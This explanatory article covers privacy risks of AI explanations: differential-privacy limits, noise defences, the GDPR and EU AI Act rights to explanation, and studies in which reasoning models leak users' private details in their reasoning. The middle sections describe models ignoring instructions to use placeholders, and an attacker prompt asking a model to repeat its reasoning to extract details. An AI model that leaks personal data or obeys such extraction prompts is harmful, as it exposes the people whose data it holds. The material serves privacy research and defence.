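### What differential privacy does to explanations

If a lender trains its model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers explanations calculated only from the finished model. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar limit for counterfactuals. If the method for finding them is differentially private with δ at 0, an attacker's average accuracy on training records and other records is at most

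1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

This is 55% when ε is 0.1 but 93% when ε is 2, so a weak setting guarantees little. The rule about odds described earlier gives a lower limit of 88% at ε = 2. The guarantee for training doesn't protect the applicant, whose record wasn't in the training data. It also doesn't automatically protect other customers' records that SHAP uses to fill in unknown inputs, or stop anyone from copying the model.

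Private training can also make explanations worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a study that found severe losses of faithfulness across many kinds of model and data. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of private models were largely uncorrelated with those of ordinary models. The private models' explanations may still be right, since models that work differently should have different explanations. But a bank that switches to private training can't assume that the reasons it gave customers before still apply.

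The lender can instead add noise to each explanation, which can protect the applicant's data too. The explanation then changes every time the lender generates it. An applicant might read that debt was the main reason for the refusal, ask again, and read that it was income. An attacker could also request many explanations and average out the noise. The lender could solve both problems for repeated requests by storing the first explanation and resending it, but this would not stop an attacker who submits many slightly different applications.

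Less formal defences may preserve more of an explanation's usefulness. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reports that limiting, hiding or adding noise to parts of the explanations reduced membership leaks by 46.5 to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. These defences offer no guarantee against a new attack, and a defence that works against membership inference may not stop copying.

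### Private data in written reasoning

Explanations from language models can leak a user's data in a more obvious way, because the written reasoning may simply repeat it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models the profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. Each model acted as an assistant and had to decide whether to share a given detail in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant. The researchers told the models to use placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details.

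The eight reasoning models mostly did not comply. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its reasoning texts, and the others in about 1% or fewer. Real details appeared in 19 to 78% of the texts, depending on the model. In most of the leaks the researchers examined by hand, the model had simply recalled the detail it was considering, as in "The user's age is 34".

When three of the models were made to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that withheld details that were inappropriate to share rose by about 10 percentage points. But the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 points.

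Reasoning can leak even when it is hidden from users. The models accidentally continued reasoning in their answers 5.6% of the time on average. The researchers also added an instruction to repeat the reasoning, as an attacker might. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one detail that asking for the model's original instructions did not.

Newer models still leak protected information in their reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models revealed protected records about other people. Depending on the model, 3 to 49% of replies contained protected information only in the reasoning. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of its answers that leaked records fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked them in either the answer or the reasoning. The larger of two Gemma 4 models exposed records in only 3% of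 replies, so leaks on this scale aren't inevitable.

Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference in that test. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) reported better results from prompts with stronger models, but weaker ones needed fine-tuning. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes training models to follow ordinary instructions about their reasoning, such as writing in a certain style, in the hope that they will then follow privacy instructions too.

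Developers differ in how much of their models' reasoning they show. In 2025, DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning in full, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave users summaries of their newest models' reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning. A summary can leave out a medical detail, though the provider's logs may still contain it in the full text. A summary can also omit the step that would have shown the user why the answer was wrong.

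Developers could also remove private details from the full text. When Green and colleagues replaced these details before the model wrote its answer, privacy improved by about 3 percentage points, but the models shared about 8 points fewer of the details they were supposed to share. Redacting only the copy that users see would avoid this loss, because the model could still use the original. This would require a good filter, however, and *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that no single filter worked best in every case. A large language model caught the most details, and a specialised detector gave the best protection when the researchers weighted details by risk, but both had trouble with some models' reasoning.

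### Using interpretability to find memorised text

Interpretability research can also protect privacy, since developers have to find memorised text in a model's weights before they can remove it directly. The loss-curvature method described at the start finds this text by looking for directions in the weights that matter to only a few passages. It uses an approximation closely related to the one that makes influence functions practical, so similar mathematics can help developers trace an answer to its sources and remove memorised text from a model.

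In sample outputs from Merullo and colleagues, the original model recited a website notice that an item "has been saved to read later from any device". The edited model wrote a different notice about saving an item, while a model treated with another method of removing memorised text kept repeating the word "measure". Given a list of numbers rising in tens, the edited model still produced the next five correctly, presumably because it could follow the pattern without memorising the list.

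The method reduces memorisation in general, but a developer who needs to delete one person's address would have to find that specific address. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit in image generators, using a different kind of curvature that describes how the loss changes with the input. That measure could show that a model had entered a phase of heavy memorisation, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data. Better tools could also help a thief who has the weights search them for secrets, so developers of open-weight models have good reason to use such tools before release.

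### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to explanations and also protects the secrets that explanations may reveal. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

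A credit-scoring company can't avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to someone else. An earlier EU judgment found that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment shows how the two kinds of protection can conflict. It concerned the phone customer mentioned earlier, whose contract would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information she received suggested that her credit was good. The company refused to say more because of its trade secrets.

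An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check the company's explanation, but it would have contained data about other people.

The CJEU decided that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the company believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person asking may see. The judges ruled that a country can't decide this in advance, as Austria's law did by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

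This arrangement lets a regulator or judge check a company's explanation without revealing the formula to its competitors, but the customer still has to trust that official to understand it. The counterfactual explanations that the judges suggested also keep most of the formula secret, although Pawelczyk and colleagues used that kind of explanation to infer whether a person's data was in the training data. A lender that gives each applicant one answer is much less likely to have its model copied than a public service that answers thousands of queries.

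Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. When a significant decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's credit, the person affected is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a human, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

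The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. People may have to wait until then to use Article 86 in practice, because it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems.
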